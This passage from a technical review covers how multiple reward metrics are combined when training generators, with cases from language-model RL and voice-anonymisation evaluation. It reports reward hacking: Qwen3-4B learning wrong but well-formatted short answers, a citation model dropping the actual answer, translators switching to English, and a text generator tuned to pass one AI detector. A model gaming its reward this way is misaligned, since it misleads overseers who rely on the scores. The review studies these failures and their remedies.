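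An output that scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 on three metrics has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 on all three (0.67 against 0.6), but a lower geometric mean (0.55 against 0.6) and a lower harmonic mean (0.42 against 0.6). The rules also differ in how much the uneven output's combined score rises when its weak metric improves. Compared with the same small gain in a strong metric, a gain in the weak one raises the average equally, the geometric mean 4.5 times as much and the harmonic mean about 20 times as much. If the combined score is the minimum, only a gain in the weak metric raises it.

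A weighted sum is easy to interpret, and every improvement raises it, but a high enough score on one metric can offset a zero on another. Talukder and colleagues trained two anonymisers, one of which turned speech into near-noise. If privacy is the equal error rate divided by 50%, and intelligibility is 1 minus the word error rate, with negative values set to 0, the noisy system scores 0.83 for privacy and 0 for intelligibility, while the usable one scores 0.42 and 0.92. A weighted sum ranks the noisy system first once privacy has more than about 69% of the weight. A weighted geometric mean ranks it last for any positive weight on intelligibility.

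Some good outputs also can't win under any weighted sum. If a generator can reach only [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0.45, 0.45], then for any weights that sum to 1, the balanced output scores 0.45 and one of the lopsided outputs scores at least 0.5. The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum would all choose the balanced output.

These stricter rules have a drawback early in training, when some metric is often at 0. If nearly every answer is wrong, a product or geometric mean scores nearly every response 0 and gives no credit for better format. The minimum has a similar problem when the weakest metric is noisy or cannot improve, because improving the other metrics does not raise the reward. The minimum also compares metrics directly, so 0.6 on one has to be about as good as 0.6 on another.

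The geometric mean is less sensitive to units, since doubling one metric for every output leaves the ranking unchanged, but it depends on where zero lies. Without the cut-off at 0, the noisy anonymiser's intelligibility would be −0.18, and two negative metrics would multiply to give a good score. Developers have trained at least one speech generator on a harmonic mean, which needs the same care over where zero lies.

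### Gates and thresholds

A gate lets one metric count only when another is high enough. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write the gated metric as

m_k if m_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Researchers trained a language model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models produce). Before training, it correctly answered 55.4% of problems from AIME, a school competition, and 85.6% of its responses ran over the limit. With an ordinary length reward, overruns fell to 0.2% and accuracy to 53.1%. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy rose to 57.7%, and 12.3% of responses ran over the limit. Short wrong answers no longer earned any reward, so training put less pressure on the model to cut its reasoning short.

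Those results came from the researchers' own variant of GRPO. With standard GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% but lowered it slightly on three of the four other test sets. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also adopted a gate on correctness, after a run in which the summed reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

A gate helps only if the generator passes it often enough to learn from the difference between passing and failing. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan a car's path. The benchmark multiplies several pass/fail checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar qualities. Training directly on this score with GRPO lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612. One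 failed check makes the whole score zero, so a plan that barely leaves the road scores the same as one that fails every check.

An equal-weighted sum did even worse, at 0.445. Progress along the route rose from 0.84 to 0.97, but the share of plans that stayed within the drivable area fell from 0.79 to 0.63. The best GRPO result, 0.774, came from giving three of the checks a target of 99% compliance and otherwise maximising the weighted average. Drivable-area compliance rose to 0.93, and progress fell slightly, to 0.80.

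The target of 99% is a threshold, and the general form of the rule is

maximise m1, subject to m2 ≥ t2, …, mK ≥ tK

The minimum equal error rates in the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge are thresholds of this kind. A leaderboard can simply exclude systems that miss them, but a training algorithm needs to know which way to move. The usual solution is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that changes during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the update as

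λ ← max(0, λ + η·(t − m))

Here m is the metric's current average, t is its threshold and η is the step size. The rule behaves like a weighted sum in which a metric's weight grows while the generator misses the threshold and shrinks once it passes.

Once a score meets its threshold, improving it further earns no credit. In a small test by Girgis and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid while keeping two kinds of violation below 1%. With their preferred method, the violation rates rose towards 1% during training, because the agent could reach its goal more easily by using the allowance. Designers should therefore set the threshold at the level they want, since they may get nothing better. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a language model, where a looser limit on harm made responses more helpful but less harmless.

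### Nominal and effective weights

The weights in a formula can be a poor guide to what drives training. GRPO learns from differences between outputs for the same prompt, so a metric that hardly varies within the group has little influence, however large its weight. Girgis and colleagues show that a component's effective weight is

w·(standard deviation of the component)/(standard deviation of the weighted sum)

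Suppose an anonymiser's score weights intelligibility at 0.7 and privacy at 0.3. If intelligibility has a standard deviation of 0.02 within a group and privacy has one of 0.10, their weighted standard deviations are 0.014 and 0.030. Privacy then has about twice the influence of intelligibility, although the designer intended intelligibility to matter more.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for GRPO, which learns from a standardised score called the advantage. If the metrics are uncorrelated and the group is large, each metric's correlation with the advantage equals the metric's standard deviation divided by that of the metrics' total. Two such metrics with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training nearly ignores the first.

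When one metric varies more than another, it can dominate the combined score and ruin the generator. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, using one metric for fidelity to the meaning and another for the readability of the Japanese, which varied more. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, since English text scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model compared its translations with those from before training and preferred the new ones only 35.6% of the time.

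Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each metric within the group before adding them up:

A = Σ (m_k − group mean of m_k)/(group standard deviation of m_k)

Each of the two uncorrelated metrics would then have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. In the Japanese task, the separate judge preferred the resulting translations 68.8% of the time. Ichihara and colleagues got similar protection by measuring each metric's mean and spread in advance and keeping them fixed, which suggests that choosing a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for every group.

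Liu and colleagues developed almost the same method, GDPO, to address a different problem. Suppose a group has two outputs, each scored on two pass/fail metrics. One output fails both, and the other passes either one or both. Standard GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (using the sample standard deviation), because dividing by the spread of the total score removes the difference between a lead of 1 and a lead of 2. Standardising each metric before adding them gives −0.71 and +0.71 when the better output passes one metric, and −1.41 and +1.41 when it passes both. GDPO then rescales these sums across the whole training batch.

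Leaving out the division altogether, as some developers do, worked less well than GDPO. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, 76% of its outputs had the right format with standard GRPO, 81% with GDPO and 0% without the division.

Standardising each metric separately doesn't prevent profile aliasing, because outputs with different scores on the individual metrics can still receive the same combined score. In a group of two outputs scoring [0,1,1] and [1,1,0], one output leads on accuracy by as much as it trails on length, so the standardised differences cancel and the pair provides no training signal. The scores also cancel in an example where Liu and colleagues expect their method to preserve a difference. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one metric and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and with equal weights each output's two standardised scores add up to zero.

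Standardising can also amplify noise. If naturalness ratings in a group differ by only 0.001, dividing by their spread gives them as much influence as a metric that varies by 0.1. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is wrong when one metric matters more or is more reliable than another, and propose adding weights after standardising. Balancing the metrics also doesn't guarantee that they improve. In their test with a quality metric that favoured long responses and another metric that penalised wrong lengths, MO-GRPO left both close to where they began. Verma lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

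Developers can correct for differences in scale and variance in advance, but it is harder to correct for one metric being easier to improve than another. In the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy at first declined. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. A model can learn to stop earlier long before it learns to solve harder problems, so even a modest length reward is enough to shorten its responses. Once Liu and colleagues made the length reward conditional on accuracy, reducing its weight had the expected, gradual effect.

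### How a fixed sum can lock in a shortcut

Yuan and colleagues tracked this process step by step in Qwen3-4B, a language model of about four billion parameters. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem and weighted accuracy, format and length equally, so a perfect response scored 3. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Responses became much shorter, and the most common reward profile became [0,1,1], a wrong answer with full scores for format and length.

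The format and length metrics rewarded qualities worth having, and the accuracy metric correctly recorded the decline. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore defines this kind of failure as a property of the combined score, not of any one component. The failure occurs when the generator with the highest combined score is worse, by the true criterion, than some other generator with a lower score.

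Yuan and colleagues call the second stage shortcut lock-in. GRPO can learn about accuracy only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every response had the same chance of being right, about 9% of groups would have contained no right answer at step 35, and 47% at step 40. As the shortcut spreads, fewer groups contain a right answer to learn from, so the model has less chance of recovering.

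Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% to 37.5% after training with fixed weights. On AIME, the hardest set, it fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. But the outcome depended on the starting model and the algorithm. Training with the same fixed weights raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model, from 8.5% to 15.9%. Qwen3-4B lost much less accuracy when GDPO replaced GRPO, ending at 52.5%. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, it ended at 54.3%.

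They found a similar shortcut when models had to answer questions with citations. When asked for a person's name, one model cited the right document, which contained the name Rob Davies, but its answer described a government department and never gave the name. With fixed weights on the metrics, Llama-3.1-8B's correctness on one set of questions fell from 21.7 to 14.8 out of 100, while its citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7.

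### Weights that adapt during training

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. It combines three signals for each metric:

- Shortfall is how far the metric's average lies below the average of all the metrics: S = softplus(k_s·(overall average − m)).
- Volatility is how much the metric varies relative to its level: V = 1 + λ·(standard deviation)/m.
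- Progress is how much the metric has recently improved, Δ: P = softplus(−k_p·Δ).

Softplus, ln(1 + e^x), is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. The constants k_s, k_p and λ set how strongly each signal acts; λ is not a Lagrange multiplier here. AMRP multiplies the signals and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. A metric gains weight when it is low, unstable or stagnant, and gains the most when it is all three.

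Suppose accuracy, format and length are each pass/fail, with pass rates of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 that have not changed lately. With the settings from the mathematics runs (k_s = k_p = 5 and λ = 1), accuracy gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others about 0.2 each. The shortcut [0,1,1], a wrong answer that passes on format and length, then scores about 0.4, while the correct but overlong answer [1,1,0] scores about 2.8.

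With AMRP, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose to 60.7%, which was also higher than with fixed weights under GDPO (57.2%) or PPO (57.8%). In the citation task, AMRP improved on fixed weights in both correctness and citations, averaged over the two question sets. For general chat, measured by helpfulness, correctness and coherence, it raised the average only from 78.9 to 79.5. Those qualities tend to improve together, so less could go wrong with a fixed sum.

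Fixing the weight on accuracy at twice that of the other two metrics was much less effective, giving 45.9%. Starting AMRP from those weights gave 57.4%, and building the preference for accuracy into AMRP throughout gave 60.2%, slightly below the result with no preference.

The size of AMRP's advantage is less certain than its direction. The main results come from single runs, and a third of the average comes from AIME, which has only 30 different problems. Yuan and colleagues tried twelve settings of the constants and the update interval. All twelve beat fixed weights, but average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%, and the two lowest results were below the untrained model's 55.9%. Their default scored highest of the twelve on these same tests. If they chose it for that reason, its score would overstate how well it works.

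AMRP also assumes that a lagging metric deserves more weight. It will increase the weight even if the score is low because the metric is broken or measures something the generator cannot do. In an anonymiser, a strong speaker verifier could keep the privacy score low, causing AMRP to shift weight from intelligibility to privacy, which might lead to the kind of noise that Talukder and colleagues produced. Yuan and colleagues note that their method doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

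### Judging a generator by the rule that trained it

AMRP achieved higher accuracy but scored worse on the other metrics, because harder problems need longer reasoning and responses that reached the limit before finishing failed on both format and length. The fixed-weight model therefore has a higher plain average across the three criteria than the AMRP model, 75.4 to 66.8. DRBO-delta, an earlier adaptive method that gives more weight to metrics that have recently improved, has the highest average, at 80.7.

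The next table applies other rules to the average scores that Yuan and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 25.6 |
| Fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 37.5 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
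| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 60.7 |

The average is the same equal-weighted sum that the fixed-weight model was trained to maximise. Using it as the final test repeats the mistake, because it gives gains from the shortcut as much weight as the training reward did. Training with fixed weights raised this score from 46.0 to 75.4, even though the model lost a third of its ability to solve the problems.

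Stricter rules don't settle which method is best either. The harmonic mean puts AMRP above fixed weights but below DRBO-delta, and only the minimum puts it first. With a weighted average that treats format and length equally, accuracy would need more than 51% of the weight for AMRP to beat fixed weights, and more than 73% for it to beat DRBO-delta. Whether accuracy deserves that much weight depends on the users. Someone who reads the solutions would probably accept some untidy ones to get more right answers, whereas a program that discards badly formatted responses might do better with DRBO-delta. A designer should choose the weights before training and report the score on each metric, so that others can apply their own weights.

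### From fixed weights to constraints

Work on composite scores had already begun to move away from fixed weights. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied, for what they believed was the first time, how far a composite of several reward models can safely be optimised. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. They used one metric for how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply and another for whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate average of other text metrics stood in for human judgement.

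Training on either metric alone first raised the score on a separate evaluation, then lowered it. The metric value at which that score starts to fall is called a proxy point. The best pair of values for the two metrics differed from the proxy points found separately, because the metrics are correlated and raising one also moves the other.

They then used these proxy points as targets. Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its starting distribution while requiring each metric to reach its target and go no further. Each metric had a Lagrange multiplier that could become negative, which pushed the metric back down if it overshot. This method ended with a better evaluation score than a weighted sum whose weights they had tuned over ten runs, and it held up better when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low or too high gave worse results.

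Most thresholds set only a minimum, so that a quality isn't lost. These targets also set a maximum, which keeps each metric within the range where it is still a fair guide. They are hard to find because a designer has to consult the true evaluation, or a good substitute, during training. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation required by searching for the targets within a single run, but they still needed the true evaluation or a substitute. They tested only two metrics in one small setting.

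Later work has mostly extended the training methods. Moskovitz and colleagues had noted that theory guaranteed good behaviour only for the average of all the models produced during training, while developers want to use the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap for language models that must meet minimum levels on several objectives. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* adapts the approach to training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its method needed only 20 further steps to adjust a model it had already trained.

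Girgis and colleagues added constraints to GRPO and found that the difference between nominal and effective weights matters here too. When they standardised only the total, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance never reached the target. Standardising each component first let the multipliers take effect, and the driving score rose from 0.743 to 0.774.

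They also compared constraints with GDPO on school mathematics problems, where the aim was short solutions. With a seven-billion-parameter model, GDPO's responses averaged 127 tokens and 76.8% were correct. When accuracy was a constraint, responses averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct. PPO with similar constraints reached 89.1%, so the benefit seems to come more from the constraint than from the algorithm. These newer methods mostly use thresholds as floors, and a metric that the designer maximises without a ceiling can still pass its proxy point.

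### Qualities outside the profile

Every rule so far takes the reward profile as its only input. Two anonymised recordings with the same privacy and intelligibility therefore get the same score from a sum, a minimum or a gate, even if one sounds natural and the other robotic. AMRP cannot give naturalness more weight when it lags, because AMRP only reweights metrics that are in the profile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about left-out attributes applies to a product or a minimum as well as to a sum.

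Ichihara and colleagues compared changing the rule for combining metrics with adding a missing metric. In their second translation task, from English into Chinese, neither metric directly checked the output's language. Before training, 14.7% of one model's translations were not in Chinese, and standard GRPO raised this to 68.7%. Standardising each metric separately reduced it to 5.6%. Keeping standard GRPO but adding a heavy penalty for any output that a language detector didn't identify as Chinese reduced it to 1.2%.

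## Scoring a generator on not being recognised

Most component metrics measure something about an output, such as how many of its words a speech-to-text system gets right. An evasion metric measures one recogniser's failure, and it gives the same score whatever the reason for that failure. If a speaker verifier cannot match an anonymised recording to its speaker, the anonymiser may have removed the signs of identity and kept everything else, which is the aim. It may instead have damaged the recording so badly that nothing in it identifies anyone, or the recording may still identify the speaker to a better verifier.

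Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, point out that removing all the speech from a recording would anonymise it perfectly and leave it useless. They add that an estimate of privacy can depend as much on the verifier as on the anonymiser. Two further measurements help to tell the cases apart:

| Why the verifier fails | Quality metrics | A stronger verifier |
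|---|---|---|
| The anonymiser has removed the signs of identity and little else | Stay good | Also fails |
| The anonymiser has damaged the recording | Get worse, if one of them covers the damage | Also fails |
| The verifier is weak | Stay good | Succeeds |

A faulty instrument also lowers quality scores but raises evasion scores. An anonymiser's designers have a reason to investigate when errors by a poor speech-to-text system lower its score. They are less likely to look for a fault when errors by a poor speaker verifier raise the score, because they are pleased with the result.

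Damaging the output can be the easiest way to raise an evasion metric. The anonymiser in *Listen to the Features* learned only to preserve the features that a speech encoder extracts from a recording, and its word error rate (WER) was 2.6%. Its developers trained other versions with an added term that rewarded the anonymiser when a small classifier could not tell who was speaking. With about 9% of the total weight on that term, the equal error rate (EER) of a verifier trained on ordinary speech rose from 21% to 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the WER rose to 100%, and the speech was unintelligible.

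When the weight of the added term was reduced to about 2%, the word error rate was still 63%. A verifier retrained on that version's speech had an equal error rate of 13.7%, compared with 11.4% for the version without the added term, so the term improved privacy by only about two points.

### How the VoicePrivacy Challenge scores anonymisers

The VoicePrivacy Challenge began in 2020, and each later edition has changed the recogniser, the qualities that count, or both. The table shows these changes for English speech, based on Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), who organised the 2024 edition, and on the 2026 rules by Miao and colleagues.

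| Edition | Attacker's verifier | Qualities with an automatic metric | Listening tests | Minimum EERs for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Several kinds, some retrained on anonymised speech | Words, distinctness of voices | Yes | None |
| 2022 | Retrained on anonymised speech | Words, distinctness of voices, intonation | Yes | 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% |
| 2024 | Retrained on anonymised speech | Words, emotion | No | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |
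| 2026 | Pretrained on artificially converted voices, then retrained on anonymised speech | Words, emotion | Planned, but not for the ranking | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |

Listeners rated naturalness and intelligibility in the first two editions. The 2024 edition had no listening tests, and its organisers also dropped the intonation metric, which they did not consider informative or reliable enough. A system could therefore do well that year even if people disliked how it sounded.

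The 2024 edition used three metrics, including the WER and the EER, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal. The test set for the EER contained 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. On unprocessed speech, the EER was 4.6% and the WER was 1.85%.

The third metric covers emotion. A classifier labels each recording as neutral, sad, angry or happy, and the recall R for an emotion is the share of recordings with that emotion that it labels correctly. The challenge uses the unweighted average recall:

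UAR = (R_neutral + R_sad + R_angry + R_happy)/4

Each emotion counts equally in the score, however many recordings it has, so always answering "neutral" would score 25%, the same as guessing. The classifier scored 71% on unprocessed speech.

The attacker in these rules has a copy of the anonymiser and uses it to anonymise the known recordings of each speaker, so that they resemble the recordings the attacker is trying to identify. The attacker also anonymises 104,014 recordings from 921 other speakers and trains the verifier on them, so the verifier can learn which traces of a voice this anonymiser leaves behind.

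*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), on the challenge's first edition, covers several attack models that differed in how much the attacker knew. According to *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021), an EER above 50% in one of the 2020 tests suggested that anonymisation had completely succeeded. But the anonymised speech still contained identifying information, and anonymisation was less effective against an attacker who adapted the verifier.

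*DiffAnon* (Ulgen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports starker results for B2, one of the organisers' own systems, which shifts the peaks in the sound spectrum that give a voice its character. A verifier trained on ordinary speech had an EER of 30.0% on B2's output, but a retrained one had an EER of 4.5%, about the same as for unanonymised speech. Almost all of the apparent privacy came from the first verifier not having been trained on speech processed this way.

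Of the 36 entries in 2024, 28 reached the minimum EER of 10%, 21 reached 20%, 15 reached 30% and six reached 40%. The organisers ranked the entries in each category by WER and, separately, by UAR, so privacy above a category's threshold did not help an entry unless it reached the next threshold.

The optimisation pressure here comes from designers' choices, not from training on the challenge's metrics. A team from Johns Hopkins University built two anonymisers. One, with an EER of 49.5%, transcribes speech and reads the transcript aloud in a new voice. The other, with an EER of 6.9%, replaces each short stretch of sound with similar sounds from another speaker. The team then entered three mixtures that choose between the two at random for each recording. Their EERs were 23.3%, 33.5% and 41.3%, each slightly above one of the thresholds. Another team entered one design at two settings, with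 EERs of 36.9% and 40.4%.

Tuning to a threshold is legitimate, and the organisers encourage entries at several levels of privacy. But it leaves many entries with little margin if the verifier is weaker than it should be.

### How adding emotion reverses a ranking

Two of the 2024 entries show how much depends on which qualities are scored alongside evasion. T8-1 is the Johns Hopkins anonymiser that reads out a transcript. T9, from a team in Nanjing, blends the voices of several speakers and adds emotional features from the original recording. The composite scores below are illustrative, as the official ranking never averages the metrics. The composites use EER/50 for privacy, 1 − WER for words and UAR/71 for emotion, so that 1 is about the best possible value of each.

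| Entry | EER | WER | UAR | Average of privacy and words | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T8-1 | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| T9 | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% | 0.83 | 0.84 |

T8-1 easily beats T9 on privacy and words, but T9 overtakes it when emotion has about 25% of the total weight and the other two metrics share the rest equally. The result also depends on how emotion is scaled. Dividing the UAR by 71 gives T8-1 a score of 0.43 for emotion, although guessing would achieve most of its 30.6%. Setting guessing to 0 and unprocessed speech to 1 reduces that score to 0.12, and the three-metric averages become 0.69 for T8-1 and 0.82 for T9.

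T8-1's two extreme results have the same cause. A transcript contains little besides the words, so reading it aloud in a new voice discards most of what a verifier could use and most of what expresses emotion. The emotion classifier recognised almost none of the sad recordings as sad after T8-1 had processed them. This would be a serious loss for a call centre that wants to find distressed callers, and a score based only on privacy and words would not have detected it.

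The official ranking instead compares T9 and T8-1 within privacy categories. T9 does not qualify for the 40% category, where T8-1 came third of six for words and fifth for emotion. In the other three categories, T9 beats T8-1 for both words and emotion. The choice between them therefore depends on how much privacy is required.

The organisers also published an unofficial combined ranking. It takes each metric's change from unprocessed speech, rescales it so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and averages the three results. This method has its own weakness, because each system's score depends on which others are in the comparison. A single system with a very high WER would push the other systems' rescaled WER scores close together.

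The conflict between privacy and expression also appears within a single anonymiser. Ulgen and colleagues' anonymiser has a setting for how much of the original prosody (intonation, loudness and timing) to keep. Moving it from full to none raised the EER of a retrained verifier from 14.5% to 20.7%, while the UAR fell from 50.8% to 45.2% and the WER rose from 4.6% to 5.6%. The correlation between the original and anonymised pitch fell from 76% to 62%. The challenge no longer measures that correlation, so an entrant who turned the setting down would be penalised for the lost intonation only to the extent that it lowered the UAR or raised the WER.

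BM3, a reference system that Miao and colleagues supplied for the 2026 edition's multilingual track, is a more extreme case. It has the same design as BM2, but BM2 keeps a modified form of the original pitch, loudness and timing, while BM3 predicts the prosody from the transcript. Averaged over four languages, the EER is 11.8% for BM2 and 40.5% for BM3, which is enough for the highest privacy category. BM3's UAR is 24.8%, which is what guessing would produce, compared with 78.9% for unprocessed speech. BM2 had already lost most of the emotion, with a UAR of 29.0%.

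### The same anonymisers against better recognisers

An extra quality metric can reveal damage, but it does not measure how good the recogniser is. The 2024 challenge organisers fixed the verifier's design, left its settings untuned and trained it only on speech from the anonymiser under test, but a real attacker has none of these restrictions.

They therefore held a second competition, in which teams tried to identify the speakers. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, define an anonymiser's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves:

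privacy = min(EER1, EER2, …, EERn)

By this definition, a test with one recogniser gives only an upper limit on how well the recordings conceal their speakers. Adding recognisers can lower this estimate but not raise it. A failed identification is weak evidence of concealment, because another recogniser may succeed, and one success proves that the recording still identifies its speaker.

The targets were three of the organisers' reference systems and four entries from 2024, each with an EER above 40%. Eleven teams submitted 55 sets of results. The best attackers reduced the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25–44% in relative terms. A relative reduction of that size would lower an EER of 40% to between 22% and 30%. None of the four entries would still have qualified for the 40% category, and the ranking of the anonymisers changed. Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that the challenge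 had overestimated privacy, though the best anonymisers still offered moderate protection, with EERs above 25%.

For six of the seven targets, the best attack came from a team that adapted an existing speaker verifier to the anonymised speech instead of training one from scratch. This is an ordinary step for anyone with access to public models, so the original EERs depended on attackers not taking it.

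An entrant can also weaken the recogniser, deliberately or not. T10-2 seemed to offer the best compromise in the 40% category, with an EER of 40.4%, a WER of 3.2% and a UAR of 60.8%. But the rules required teams to anonymise the verifier's training recordings with the same random choice of voices as the test recordings, and T10-2's team had not done so. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this may have weakened the attacker and inflated the EER. The organisers retrained the verifiers themselves, but they used training recordings that each team had anonymised, so retraining could not correct the problem. Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation*, also warn that a poorly trained verifier can exaggerate privacy.

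The organisers replaced the verifier for 2026. The new one starts from a model pretrained on 94,000 hours of speech. It is then trained on about 9,000 hours of speech in which software has changed the speaker's voice, and finally on the output of the anonymiser under test. The next table gives the EERs of four reference systems carried over unchanged from 2024. Its last column shows the results after the organisers fixed a bug in the 2026 tools and revised the list of test pairs.

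| Anonymiser | Verifier trained on ordinary speech | 2024 verifier, retrained | 2026 verifier, retrained | 2026, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 (shifts spectral peaks) | 30.0% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| B3 (resynthesises from a phonetic transcript) | 44.7% | 27.3% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| B4 (regenerates speech with an audio language model) | 48.8% | 30.3% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| B5 (compresses features from a speech recogniser) | 49.6% | 34.3% | 21.3% | 17.1% |

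B5's privacy protection is either almost perfect or in the lowest of the four privacy categories, depending on the recogniser. B4 protects speakers better than B3 in the 2024 test but worse in the 2026 test. The word error rates of all four systems changed by less than one percentage point between the two editions.

Another cause of the drop after 2024 is that the 2026 test also compares men's voices with women's, and such pairs are probably easier to tell apart. *LiveAnon* (2026) tests a new anonymiser under both sets of rules and reports the EERs separately, because the stronger attacker makes them impossible to compare directly. The organisers kept the thresholds at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so a minimum EER of 30% was much harder to meet in 2026 than in 2024. A designer who sets such a minimum has to specify the recogniser too.

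Small changes in the recogniser can determine whether an entry near a threshold qualifies. The best system in *Listen to the Features* qualified for the lowest category with an EER of 11.4%. With the corrected tools, its EER was 8.9%, below the 10% minimum, although the anonymiser had not changed.

### What the metrics still miss

Even with a strong verifier, an EER describes the average speaker, and an average can hide people who have no protection at all. Suppose that a verifier always recognises a share x of speakers and can only guess about the rest. At a threshold where it wrongly accepts a share f of different-speaker pairs, it misses (1 − x)(1 − f) of the same-speaker pairs. Setting the two equal gives

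EER = (1 − x)/(2 − x)

If the verifier always recognises one speaker in ten, the EER is still 47%. If it always recognises one in three, the EER is 40%, which still meets the challenge's highest threshold.

Real results contain milder versions of this problem. T33-2, a 2024 entry, qualified for the 30% category with an average EER of 30.5%, but its EER was 37.0% for men and 23.9% for women. BM3 averaged 40.5% in the multilingual track, with about 46% or 47% for French, Spanish and German but only 22.7% for English. A service that chose BM3 for English-speaking customers based on that average would get just over half the EER it expected.

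The threshold in the definition also favours the anonymiser. An attacker can choose a threshold other than the one where both kinds of error are equally common, for example by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer speakers. Chandra and colleagues note that, if the verifier's scores are well calibrated, the EER is an upper bound on the attacker's total error rate. Privacy law also uses different criteria, such as whether someone can link a recording to a person or single that person out of a group.

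They tested an alternative, similarity rank disclosure, which measures how much a recording reveals about its speaker. For each anonymised recording, they ranked 40 known speakers by similarity and recorded the true speaker's position. If p is the probability that the true speaker has a certain rank, the disclosure at that rank is

log2(40) − log2(1/p) bits

Perfect anonymisation makes every rank equally likely, so p is 1/40 and the disclosure is zero. If the true speaker ranks first 20% of the time, a first-place rank discloses 3 of the 5.3 bits needed to identify one speaker among 40.

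By this test, T10-2 was the weakest of the four 2024 entries examined, and its true speakers often ranked near the top. B5's ranks were almost evenly spread, even though its official EER was lower than T10-2's (34.3% against 40.4%). This fits the suspicion that T10-2's EER was too high.

In the same experiment, Chandra and colleagues compared the features of a standard verifier, which mostly capture timbre (the tone colour of a voice), with features that capture rhythm, accent and speaking style. The standard features identified speakers slightly better on unprocessed speech. After anonymisation, the features for rhythm and style ranked the true speaker first more often for six of the seven systems. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, explain that most anonymisers concentrate on disguising timbre and that standard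 verifiers also focus on timbre. A standard verifier can therefore make an anonymiser look successful because it misses the cues that the anonymiser left unchanged.

The quality metrics have gaps as well. The output of the best system in *Listen to the Features* had few more word errors than unprocessed speech, but three automatic raters gave it an average of 1.63 for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.11 for the originals. The system's developers left naturalness out of the training objective because they wanted to share recordings for computers to analyse. They acknowledge that the output would not suit social scientists who have to listen to the recordings and label them.

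A low WER does not guarantee intelligible speech either. Tomashenko and colleagues cite earlier results in which WER did not reliably agree with listeners' judgements. They also list conditions the challenge hardly covers, including background noise, phone lines, children's voices, speech disorders and several people talking at once. The English privacy tests use clean recordings of people reading audiobooks. Disguising the voice perfectly does not protect a caller who gives a name and address, because the challenge requires anonymisers to preserve the words.

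### Evasion metrics that nobody intended

Voice anonymisation has an unusually well-developed evaluation, but the underlying problem also arises in text. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) describe a text generator they entered in a shared task. It passed the detector used in training 98.5% of the time, with shorter, simpler and less varied text, but the team's submissions placed only sixth and seventh against unseen detectors.

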